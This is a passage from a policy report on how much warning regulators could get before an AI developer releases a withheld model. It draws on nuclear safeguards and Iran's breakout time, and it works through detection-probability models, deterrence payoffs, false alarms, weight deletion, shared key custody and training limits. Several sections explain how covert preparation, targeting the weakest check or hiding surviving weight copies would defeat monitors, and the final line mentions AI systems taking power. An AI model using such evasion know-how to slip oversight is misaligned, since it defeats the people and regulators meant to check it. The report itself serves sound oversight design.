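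Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged in September 2026 to admit evaluators to work inside their companies. OpenAI began to carry out its pledge on 16 November, when it signed agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research's four-month assessment would run until mid-March 2027 if it began on signing. An assessor should ask both companies whom the evaluators may tell and whether the company can delay or edit their reports, because outsiders get no extra warning if an evaluator who discovers a nearly finished launch can tell only the company's managers.

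The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is also voluntary, so breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own. But a large developer that made misleading claims about keeping such promises might violate the state laws on false statements, if the claims concerned how it manages catastrophic risk. A large developer that wrote a promise into its SB 53 framework would have to keep it or face a penalty. An assessor can therefore learn something from where a company puts a promise, since a company that moves one from a blog post into that framework can be penalized for breaking it.

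### Mythos Preview and the first risk report

A case from early 2026 shows why the wording of such a promise matters. On 24 February, Anthropic published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and its first risk report under that policy. According to the policy, a risk report covers every model Anthropic has publicly released by then, as well as internal models that Anthropic determines could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Also on 24 February, Anthropic gave its own staff access to an early version of Mythos Preview.

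After the system card revealed that date in April, outside commentators asked whether the February report should have covered the model. They had some reason to think it should have. According to the card, Anthropic had held the 24-hour alignment review because it already suspected the model was unusual.

The policy's wording supports a different answer, because the duty depends on what Anthropic has determined, and suspecting that a model is dangerous, even strongly, is different from having determined it. On 24 February, most of the published tests were still to come.

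The report and the model's internal release share a date. This is poor evidence of a plan to keep the model out of the report, though some of the commentators found it odd. Outsiders can't tell which came first, a question Anthropic could have avoided by giving staff the model a day later. The commentators also asked whether the internal release would have violated the previous version of the policy. Anthropic does not appear to have answered either question publicly.

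Anthropic may well have kept to the letter of its policy. More generally, a duty to disclose that depends on the developer deciding that a model poses significant added risk is weakest at the start of internal use, when the developer has tested the model least. It also gives the developer a reason to delay that decision. An assessor with access could ask for the dated record of Anthropic's decision about Mythos Preview and compare it with the dates of the tests.

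If the February report had mentioned the model, the public could have learned that a more capable model existed up to 42 days before the system card appeared, though probably not that partners would have it by 7 April. Under SB 53, in force since January, even the state might not have learned of the model before the announcement. If Anthropic had filed a three-monthly summary on 23 February, the next would have been due on 23 May, 46 days after it announced partner access. The company may have filed sooner, but such filings are confidential. The EU's notification duty could in principle have required Anthropic to report the model during training, before staff had it, if the Act covered the model at that stage.

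### Steps that no rule reaches

The table below compares the rules with the steps to release. "State reports" are the reports developers write under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. "Evaluators" means only evaluators working inside the companies.

None of the legal duties or promises described here specifically requires a developer to disclose that it has made a model cheaper to serve, reserved computing capacity or signed up users. They focus most on building and testing safeguards.

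| Step | State reports | Illinois audit | EU Act and code | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training | No | No | Notification of a large model, if the Act covers it | Perhaps, through evaluators |
| Capability tests | Before release, only as part of an internal-use assessment | Test records, up to a year later | Model report before market release | Anthropic's risk reports, for internal models it judges riskier; evaluators |
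| Safeguards | Mostly at release | Compliance with the framework, up to a year later | Model report before market release | Government testing before broad release; evaluators |
| Outside testing | Summary at release | Perhaps, if the framework requires it | Perhaps, in the model report | Known to the testers themselves |
| Cost reduction | No | No | No | No |
| Serving capacity | No | No | No | No |
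| Approval | No | Afterwards, through internal controls | No | Perhaps, through evaluators |
| Signing up users | No | No | No | No |
| Rollout to partners | By the day of release | Afterwards | Before release, if it counts as placing the model on the market | No fixed notice |
| Rollout to the public | By the day of release | Afterwards | Before release | Government access before broad release, with no minimum period |

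## Comparing the time to release with the time to detection

Developers don't have to report several of the steps to release, so a monitor has to find out about them in other ways, and soon enough to act. The monitor's *detection time* is the time from when an activity starts to when the monitor discovers it. Nuclear inspectors have long had to decide how short this time needs to be.

### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

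The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert material from civil nuclear sites to weapons. It starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might let a state make one bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that weapons need in high concentration. The agency then estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb.

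Inspectors should detect a diversion in about the time that conversion would take, according to the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary. That edition, which the agency has since replaced, gives these goals:

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in oxides and other compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
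| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals determine how often inspectors visit, but they only loosely match the time a state would need to make the parts. If a state took metal the day after a monthly visit, it could finish the parts about three weeks before the next one. Meeting the goal therefore doesn't guarantee any warning for the most dangerous material.

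In its conversion times, the IAEA assumes that the state already has the factories it needs, has practised on dummy parts, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. An AI monitor could be equally pessimistic and assume that a developer has finished every step the monitor can't check. In the worked example of the steps to release, that could mean planning for 7 days instead of 77. The 2001 edition allows longer detection times only where the agency has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. An AI monitor could similarly start with the short time and lengthen it when it has evidence that work remains.

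The IAEA also plans for a state that takes a significant quantity of nuclear material in small amounts over a long period. Frequent visits are meant to catch sudden diversion, while inspectors should detect gradual diversion when they balance the accounts for the whole period. Much covert preparation would probably be gradual. A few reserved servers or one new contract may look trivial, so a monitor might have to combine a year of records to notice the pattern.

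### Iran's breakout time

The IAEA fits its inspections to the time a state would need to make a bomb. The negotiators of the 2015 deal with Iran instead lengthened that time. They used "breakout time" narrowly, to mean the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the deal this was two to three months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. The deal limited Iran's centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. It also capped Iran's stock at 300 kg of gas enriched to 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% used in weapons. These limits raised the breakout time to at least a year.

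The negotiators chose a year because governments respond slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council at the time, as writing that the year was meant to leave enough time "to generate an international response". American and IAEA officials were confident they would detect a breakout attempt. If they were right, most of the year would be left for choosing a response and carrying it out. A State Department official recalled that the figure also helped to explain and sell the deal.

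The United States left the deal in 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded its limits. Published estimates of the breakout time then fell steeply.

| Period or date of estimate | Time to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb |
|---|---|
| Before the deal | 2–3 months |
| Under the deal | At least 1 year |
| March 2022 | As little as 1 week |
| May 2025 | Probably less than 1 week |

Other estimates differ somewhat. Colin Kahl, a US official, told Congress that the time Iran needed to make enough fissile material for one bomb had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to "about 12 days", according to the television station KEYT. The Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* says that by late 2024 Iran could have made enough for five or six bombs in under two weeks.

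The main reason for the fall is that Iran had already done much of the enrichment. Enriching uranium from 20% or 60% to weapons grade takes relatively little work, and the IAEA estimates that Iran has 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% and another 184.1 kg enriched to up to 20%. Iran built up this stock while inspectors were still reporting on it. A developer that trains and tests a withheld model can similarly make the remaining time to release much shorter without releasing the model.

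Iran had also installed more and better centrifuges and learned to run them. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* points out that Iran could dilute or export the uranium and remove the machines, but would keep the knowledge. US officials thought that even a full return to the deal's limits would have left the breakout time below a year. An AI developer that cancelled its server reservations and dismissed its launch team would also keep some of what it had learned, so its time to release would stay shorter than it was before the preparation.

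Even when Iran could have made the uranium for a bomb in a week, the bomb itself would have taken longer, because Iran also needed a working design, a system of explosives to compress the uranium, and the skill to cast and machine it. In 2015 American intelligence agencies thought this work would take about a year and could go on in parallel with enrichment, which would also have taken about a year. The time to a weapon was the longer of the two periods, so the total was about a year. The time to release is calculated the same way when capacity and the other steps run in parallel. By April 2022 the uranium would have taken only a week, but an official still estimated about a year for the weapon work, so the total had hardly changed. In March 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior American military officer, said "several months" without explaining his assumptions.

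Nobody outside Iran seems to have a reliable figure now. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors after the airstrikes of June 2025, and the Congressional Research Service calls the programme's status unclear in its October 2026 update.

Another weakness of the one-year figure was its assumption that Iran would use its declared facilities, where inspectors would almost certainly have caught it. The US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. An assessor would make the same mistake by estimating how long a public launch from a known data centre would take when the developer was more likely to give the model to a few officials.

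A short breakout time is also weak evidence that a state intends to break out. The Congressional Research Service (2022) cites Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence official, who thought Iran "unlikely" to try even with a breakout time of less than a year. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* argues that breakout measures capacity, not intent. In 2025, when Iran's estimated breakout time was under a week, US intelligence still judged that it was not building a weapon.

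### The chance of finding out in time

The warning-time calculation at the start of this report gave the monitor a fixed delay of 14 days. In practice, detection depends partly on luck. An employee may talk in the first week or never, and an inspector may ask the right question or the wrong one. A simple way to include luck is to suppose that findings arrive at random, at an average rate of m per month. The chance of at least one finding within w months is then

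1 − e^(−m × w)

The formula comes from dividing the period into many short intervals, each with the same small chance of a finding. The monitor misses the activity only if every interval passes without one. Multiplying the chances of no finding in each interval gives e^(−m × w), which the formula subtracts from 1.

Suppose m is 0.5, or one finding every two months on average. This rate and the others below are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for AI. The 77-day path lasts 2.53 months, so the monitor has a 72% chance of finding it before release. The 7-day path lasts 0.23 months, so the chance is 11%.

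A monitor has some chance of detecting a quick release in time if the detection delay is random. With a fixed delay of 14 days, it always detects a 7-day release too late. If the delay is exponentially distributed with a mean of 14 days, the chance of detection within 7 days is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%.

But a finding on the last day is of little use. If the monitor needs 14 days to act, only findings in the first 63 days of the 77-day path count, and the chance falls from 72% to 64%. For the 7-day path, it falls from 11% to zero. Anyone applying the formula should therefore first subtract the time needed to act from w.

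### Counting the preparation

The 11% is also misleading, because it covers only the final week. If the developer spent 70 days preparing, the monitor had 70 more days in which to find something. To include them, multiply each period by its own rate and add the results:

chance of a finding = 1 − e^(−(preparation rate × months of preparation + final rate × months of final steps))

The table keeps the final rate at 0.5 a month and varies the rate for preparation. Its last column counts only findings that leave the monitor 14 days to act.

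| Assumed findings per month during preparation | Chance of a finding before release | Chance of a finding at least 14 days before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 91% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 64% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 29% | 19% |
| 0 | 11% | 0% |

If preparation is as visible as the final steps, the total chance of detection is 72%, the same as if the developer had done all the work after the decision. Secrecy helps the developer only when preparation is harder to see than the final steps. In the row for 0.1, for example, the chance falls to 29%. If preparation is easier to see, perhaps because the developer has to approach many future customers, starting early makes detection more likely.

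A rate of 0.1 is conceivable. The earlier example of fifty people, each with a 1% chance per year of exposing a project, gives about 0.04 findings a month from leaks alone. Interviews, audits and records would have to supply the rest, and they may not, because most preparation looks like ordinary work. The 0.5 for the final steps could also be far too high for a release to a few users, which might require little more than creating accounts.

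Secrecy can also prolong the work. If hiding the preparation cuts the rate from 0.5 to 0.1 but doubles the time from 70 days to 140, the chance of a finding before release is 44%, which is still much better for the developer than 72%. The preparation would have to take five times as long, almost a year, for the delay to cancel the benefit of secrecy.

Keeping a model ready also carries a risk. Suppose the developer finishes the 70 days of hidden preparation and then keeps the model ready for a year, with retests and software updates that produce findings at the same rate of 0.1 a month. The total chance of a finding rises from 29% to 79%. A developer that only stored the weights would run much less risk, but its preparation would gradually go out of date.

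A monitor with limited resources should usually spend them on watching for the preparation, because it lasts ten times as long as the final steps. Raising the detection rate during preparation from 0.1 to 0.2 a month increases the total chance of detection as much as raising the rate during the final steps from 0.5 to 1.5 a month, and it leads to earlier detection. The exception is a step just before release that is very easy to check, such as a required notice to a regulator.

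### How much detection is enough to deter

The highest chance of detection in the table is 91%, and a real monitor may do much worse. This matters less if the aim is to discourage cheating than if it is to catch every attempt. Gan uses the same detection formula to calculate how much monitoring would persuade two countries to keep to a pause.

In the main example, the follower is a country six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader must notice and restart before the follower catches up. The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. Gan sets the restart time to zero, so at the beginning of the pause the window is the full catch-up time of 12 months.

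Each country's decision depends on what it expects to gain. Gan assigns these payoffs to a country:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

If the leader catches the follower in time, it restarts, and both countries are back in a race worth 1.0 to each. With a chance p of being caught, a secret advance is therefore worth p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 on average. The follower has no reason to cheat if this is no more than the 2.5 it gets by complying, which requires

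p ≥ (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.7 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 32%

The threshold is low because a country that cheats loses more if it is caught than it gains if it succeeds. Success adds 0.7 to what it would have had anyway, while if caught it loses 1.5. A 32% chance of a finding within a 12-month window requires a rate of only 0.032 findings a month, so the average wait for a finding would be about 31 months.

At this level of monitoring, 68% of attempts would still succeed. The monitoring works by making an attempt not worth the risk. A government might still try if it values a lead more highly than Gan assumes or thinks the monitoring is weaker than it is, and the other country would then probably find out too late. A regulator that has to protect people from a dangerous capability needs a higher standard than deterrence, because a release can harm them even if it wasn't worth the risk for the developer.

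Catching most secret advances can require more monitoring than the countries would pay for. By Gan's formula, limiting the success rate of secret advances to 10% over a 12-month window requires a detection rate of 0.19 a month, six times the rate needed for deterrence. At the assumed cost of monitoring, neither country would pay for a rate above 0.056 a month, because the agreement would then be worth less to it than racing. That rate would catch slightly under half of all attempts within the window. The payoffs and costs are illustrative, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values behind them.

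### Why the window shrinks

The 12-month window shrinks during the pause, as the catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. The follower catches up by copying the leader and by doing its own research. Copying slows as the gap narrows, so the follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research. That is why it initially needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

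Computing power grows during the pause, which speeds up the follower's own research. At Gan's assumed rate, that research would go four times as fast after two years, from the same starting point. Copying does not get faster, so the catch-up time falls by about half instead of three quarters.

A shorter window requires more monitoring for the same deterrence. By month 24, the required rate has risen from 0.032 to 0.067 findings a month, which is more than either country would pay for. In this example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months, or after 10.9 months if the leader responds slowly and needs two months to restart.

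Rivals that are closer together have less time from the start. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Competing AI companies may resemble this case more than the main one.

A fixed detection standard can also become useless as a pause continues. A monitor that needs ten months to find a secret advance is fast enough on the first day of the pause. A year later, the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up, so the same monitor would find the advance too late. Parties to a long pause would have to tighten the standard on a schedule or lengthen breakout time with one of the measures in the next section.

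Gan's model describes a developer catching up in capability, whereas a developer preparing a quick release already has the capability. In Gan's example, a follower overtakes a leader that is waiting out a 36-month pause, but the leader restarts and overtakes it again, so the follower doesn't reach the most advanced stage of AI first. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. Release meets this condition more easily, since a government could use a withheld ability to find software flaws on the day it received it.

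The payoffs still give a rough idea of how hidden preparation could affect deterrence. To deter a developer with the same gains and losses, the monitor would need a 32% chance of finding a release in time. Its chance is 72% for a visible 77-day path but 29% with hidden preparation. To reach 32% when it can see only the final 7 days, the monitor would need to average about 1.7 findings a month, or one every 18 days. A developer's real gains and losses could be very different, so the closeness of 29% and 32% is a coincidence.

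### Findings that fail together

The formula assumes that each interval brings an independent chance of a finding. This is probably its least realistic assumption. The channels a monitor relies on may all work or all fail for the same reason. For example, a project team may be so small and loyal that no informant, auditor or interviewer learns anything from it.

Suppose a monitor is equally likely to be in one of two situations. Either its channels work well and produce 1 finding a month, or the developer has evaded all of them and they produce none. The average rate is still 0.5 a month, but the chance of a finding over 77 days is 92% in the first situation and zero in the second, which averages to 46% instead of 72%. Watching for longer doesn't help much, because the average chance can never exceed 50%. The American failure to detect India's preparations in 1998 was partly of this kind,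 since India had learned how to avoid the satellites.

A developer can also choose which checks to face. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a system's overall chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational violator will go where it is least likely to be caught. If a monitor has a 90% chance of noticing preparations for a public launch and a 10% chance of noticing a release to a few officials, and the developer would be content with either, the monitor should assume its chance of detection is close to 10% rather than the average of the two.

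The nuclear record supports this. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the IAEA's earlier inspections, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The strongest later systems had no known major failures, which is encouraging, but there were few known attempts to test them, and an undiscovered violation wouldn't appear in the record. A monitor that estimated its detection rate from sites it already visits would very likely overestimate its chance of finding violations elsewhere.

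### False alarms

The comparison so far assumes that every finding is correct. Real monitors also raise alarms about innocent activity, and when few developers are cheating, most alarms can be false even if the monitor is fairly good.

Suppose a monitor makes 1,000 checks, each covering one developer for 77 days, and in 10 of them the developer is covertly preparing a release. Suppose also that the monitor detects 72% of these preparations and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other checks. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives 5% as the usual upper limit for false alarms when inspectors check accounts of nuclear material. An AI monitor might have a higher false alarm rate because it has nothing as easy to measure as plutonium.

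| | Covert preparation | No covert preparation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 7 | 50 | 57 |
| No alarm | 3 | 940 | 943 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only about 7 of the 57 alarms (13%) are correct. If hidden preparation cuts the detection rate to 29%, about 3 of 52 alarms (6%) are correct. An alarm still raises the probability of covert preparation from 1% to 13%, but accusing a developer on that basis alone would be reckless.

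A second check can help a great deal. Suppose inspectors interview staff after each alarm, and the interviews confirm 90% of real cases and wrongly confirm 5% of innocent ones. About 6.5 real cases and 2.5 innocent ones remain, so 72% of confirmed alarms are correct. The interviews help only if they don't repeat the original mistake. If an unannounced product caused the alarm and staff aren't allowed to discuss it, the interviews could easily make the developer look guiltier.

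The second check also takes time. If it takes 14 days, it can't finish before a 7-day release, and the monitor will have to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting until after the release. Some developers could therefore be asked to agree in advance to a much faster check, such as a call to a named person who can show the status of every approval within a day.

A monitor can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before it raises an alarm, but it will then miss more real cases. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how this trade-off affected talks on a nuclear test ban in 1963. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the parties needed inspections to settle doubtful cases. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley argues that both numbers were political judgements about how much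 doubt to accept, not scientific ones. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, so the 1963 treaty exempted underground tests.

Gan's model leaves out false findings of cheating, but a small extension shows how they could weaken deterrence by making compliance less valuable. Suppose an honest country has a 20% chance that a false alarm will end the pause and start a race. Complying is then worth 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 2.2 instead of 2.5. For cheating to be no better than complying, the chance of catching a cheat has to rise from 32% to (3.2 − 2.2) ÷ 2.2, or about 45%.

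### A responder who is willing to act

Detection deters cheating only if the country or developer that might cheat expects a response. In Gan's main example, the leader prefers restarting to waiting once it has caught the follower cheating, because a race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. That preference depends on how dangerous a race is. Gan also tries a version in which a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that point the leader would rather let the follower advance than race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race less dangerous. At the assumed cost of monitoring, the agreement is worth having only from then until month 10.4.

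The same difficulty could arise with release. If a company threatens to answer a rival's unprotected release with one of its own, the rival may reasonably doubt that the company would do something so dangerous. A regulator's threat to suspend access to a model is easier to believe, because carrying it out doesn't add to the danger.

A response can also come too late. Daley says that a system that discovers a prohibited training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He proposes agreeing on graduated consequences beforehand, starting with measures such as extra inspections. This would shorten the response time, which matters most for the shortest paths to release. A regulator that needs 30 days to decide what to do can't stop a 7-day release, even if it learns of the decision to release within the hour.

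## Choosing a response

A monitor has enough warning only if it can finish acting before the release. Otherwise, it can try to lengthen the time to release, detect the preparation earlier or respond faster. It can also try to reduce what developers withhold, which leaves less to release by surprise.

Most published proposals aim to lengthen the time, but mainly the time to build a new model rather than to release an existing one.

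### Limits based on breakout time

The September 2026 essay that applied breakout time to AI proposes basing the limits of a pause on response time. The parties would decide how long they need to notice a violation and react, then forbid any model from which a skilled, well-funded team could reach gravely dangerous capabilities sooner than that. The essay argues for a limit based on time rather than capability because AI systems speed up AI research. Going from 80% to 100% of the way to danger takes less time than going from 60% to 80%, so a violator who starts from a harmless model could soon have a dangerous one.

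The essay calls for a breakout time of at least two to three years so that we can be confident of getting one year. If estimates of AI progress are wrong by a factor of three, a three-year breakout time could turn out to be one year, and a one-year breakout time four months. The essay acknowledges that the one-year figure is somewhat arbitrary.

The parties could reach the target by restricting models, chips or both. In the essay's example, allowing GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might give the same breakout time as allowing only the weaker Claude Fable 5 with twice as many. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the parties would have to tighten one of the limits. This is sensible in principle, but each change would depend on an estimate of breakout time that the parties could dispute. Published estimates differed even for Iran, where inspectors could measure the uranium.

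Chip limits mainly lengthen training. They might also delay a public launch, but a release to a few dozen users could need as few as the 64 chips assumed earlier. Any realistic limit would leave a large developer with at least that many.

If a developer already has a gravely dangerous model, its breakout time is zero, no matter how few chips it has. The essay therefore proposes destroying the weights of some existing models, at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. It calls this choice a gut instinct.

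### Deleting the weights

After a successful deletion, the developer would have to retrain the model, which could delay its release by months. But a single surviving copy would remove that delay, and it is hard to be sure that none exists. A model that staff have used for months may be in backups, on test servers and in several data centres.

Suppose a model has been in 20 places, and inspectors are 98% sure that each one no longer holds a copy. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are clear is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so there is about a one in three chance that a copy survives. To be 95% sure overall, the inspectors would have to be about 99.7% sure of each place. These figures cover only the places the inspectors know about, and a developer that wanted to keep a copy would put it somewhere else.

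The inspectors would also have to decide what counts as the same model. A deletion order would need to cover the helpful-only versions, other models trained from the same base, and training snapshots, which can be nearly as capable as the final version. If GPT-6.2 Astra does share a base with GPT-6.1 Astra, deleting only the shelved model would achieve very little.

Even after complete deletion, the developer still has its know-how and chips. Suppose the original training took 60 days on 100,000 chips. With the same chips, the developer could repeat it in 60 days or less, because it already knows which methods work. If a chip limit left it with 10,000, the same run would take 600 days. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that began a year later on 10,000 chips would take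 200 days. A long delay therefore requires limits on chips and research as well as deletion, and Scher and colleagues' draft treaty includes both limits.

Deletion also leaves a violator free to start from the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. The breakout-time essay puts these six to eight months behind the leading closed models. Its author thinks that AI systems capable of improving themselves without human help are one to two years away at the current pace. On those figures, destroying every closed model would leave 18 to 32 months. The low end is short of the two-year minimum, so chip limits would have to make up the difference.

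A developer that expects an order to destroy dangerous models has a reason to hide copies or avoid tests that would show a model is dangerous. Deletion also takes the model away from people who use it for defence, such as Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, and from researchers studying why it misbehaves. Deletion is therefore reasonable when a cooperative developer has a model that nobody needs and that has never left a few well-guarded machines. A developer suspected of covert preparation is the most likely to have kept a copy, so deletion is a poor choice in that case.

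### Shared custody

Finke mentions proposals under which parties to an agreement would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any party could halt development by withholding its key. Finke hopes for something like this but assumes in the analysis that it doesn't exist.

The same idea could apply to a single withheld model. The developer would encrypt the weights and split the key between itself, a regulator and an independent body, so that any two of them could unlock the model. The developer could not run the model alone, and the regulator could not block it without the independent body's support. Unlike deletion, this is reversible and keeps the model available for defence and research.

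Custody has the same problem with copies, because encrypting one copy doesn't protect the others. It therefore works best if it begins before copies spread, either when training ends or, preferably, during training. It also has to cover each group of users separately. Once the custodians have unlocked a model for the developer's researchers, the developer might be able to let 50 officials use the same running copy. To prevent this, the custodians would need to control who can send requests as well as the weights, which would probably require the closely watched data centres that Scher and Thiergart proposed.

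States may object that custody gives a rival a veto. A country that relied on a model to defend its power grid would not want another country to be able to switch the model off during a crisis. This objection is strong against custody of everything a country runs, but weaker against custody of a model that its owner says it doesn't intend to use. If the owner refuses custody even of that model, the refusal is some evidence that the intention isn't firm, although the owner might also refuse because it fears theft.

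### Withdrawal notice and training limits

An agreement can require advance notice of withdrawal instead of controlling the model. Finke chose four months' notice so that members could leave in time to stay ahead of an outside state that had enough chips to catch up and was starting to build a data centre. The fastest large data centre project so far took four months, while the fastest planned one at the gigawatt scale would take 12. Finke finds that the notice period falls at the 28th percentile of those in 86 international agreements that other researchers had analysed, so most of those agreements require longer notice.

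Four months would be ample for a regulator that needs 30 days. But the agreement Finke has in mind caps the computing used for training. A member could release a model it had already trained without exceeding the cap, so it would not need to withdraw or give notice. To provide warning of a release, the agreement would have to require notice of the release itself.

States also disagree about whether a withdrawal is valid. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires a departing state to describe the extraordinary events behind its decision, and the United Nations still doesn't recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate. An AI agreement would be easier to apply if the notice period ran from a dated message, whether or not other members accepted the reasons.

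The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The 10²⁴ limit is strict, at a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the limit allows. But the treaty would let people continue to use existing models, so it would not stop a developer from releasing one it had already trained.

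A treaty limit on training might still delay the release of an unfinished model. If the limit counted the training a model had already received, a developer could not lawfully train a shelved base model further to repair its faults. That would keep a model like GPT-6.1 Astra at a low level of readiness for as long as the treaty lasted. The limit would not affect a model that needed only safeguards or servers.

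Scher and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They argue for stopping before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by being run. After that point, governments would have to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive measures than their draft treaty contains. They wrote in 2025, before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. People disagree about whether developers have since passed that point, but a treaty drafted now would need rules for the models developers are already withholding.

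In the draft, Scher and colleagues also answer critics who say that keeping AI chips makes breakout too quick. If the parties scrapped the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would rather keep the chips, so that people could keep using today's AI, and rely on monitoring and a strong will to enforce the rules. This trade is defensible for preventing new training, but it leaves in place all the hardware a developer needs to release a withheld capability.

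### Limits based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits until they could better understand and monitor their models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for basing these limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*, he thinks AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, after which progress might outpace safety work.

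A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. To measure perplexity, researchers give it text that it didn't see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Then

log-perplexity = the average of −ln(probability assigned to the actual next token)

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose a model gave one token a probability of 80% and the next 25%. The two values of −ln are 0.22 and 1.39, so the log-perplexity is about 0.80. The perplexity is e^0.80, or about 2.2, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens. Better predictions give a lower score.

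OpenAI's scores fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%. Pachocki reports that a model with a score of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, even though this improvement in probability looks modest. He expects more transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

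Perplexity can be misleading as a way to compare different companies' models, because companies divide text into tokens differently. If a model gives a word a probability of 25% as a single token, the word contributes 1.39 to the average. If another model splits the same word into two tokens and gives each 50%, it has predicted the word equally well, but each token contributes only 0.69. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear closer to any fixed limit.

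This problem seems solvable. Microsoft used OpenAI's test text and its method of dividing text into tokens, and reported a score of 0.819 for one of its own models. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested that companies that divide text differently could measure prediction error per byte instead of per token. They would still need to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data.

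Perplexity also misses improvements made after pre-training, a more basic weakness that Pachocki acknowledges. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* quotes him as saying that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, so nearly all of the large improvement between them came from work that perplexity doesn't measure.

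Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much models improve without a drop in perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on an index that combines many capability tests rose 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the frontier gained 10 points in a year, models held at a fixed perplexity would still gain about 5. A limit on perplexity would therefore slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to closed models, particularly if a limit led companies to put all their effort into other methods of improving them.

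The proposed limit would do little to restrain the release of an existing model, because a model's perplexity stays the same when the developer builds safeguards, reserves servers or signs up users. Developers would probably accept only a limit that their existing models have not reached, and Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. The limit would also let a developer improve a withheld model by reinforcement learning, as OpenAI planned to do in the large run it paused in August 2026.

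Two other parts of the proposal may be more useful to a monitor. Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68–0.70 range, and to have others challenge the safety case for each one, by the time anyone first uses it. If "first use" includes use by staff, this would add a check before the quickest kind of release. He has also published scores for OpenAI's models, including one beyond GPT-6.2, even though this helps competitors. If such scores were published regularly, a monitor would learn that a more capable model exists, but not how ready it is. thezvi thinks Anthropic may find it legally difficult to publish its own scores before 14 December 2026, when the quiet period after its stock market listing ends.

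### Whether to release sooner

Developers could also reduce the danger of surprise by withholding less, since a monitor needs no warning of a release that has already happened. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues for this, although it focuses more on the risk of AI systems, or the few people who control them, taking power than on sudden releases.

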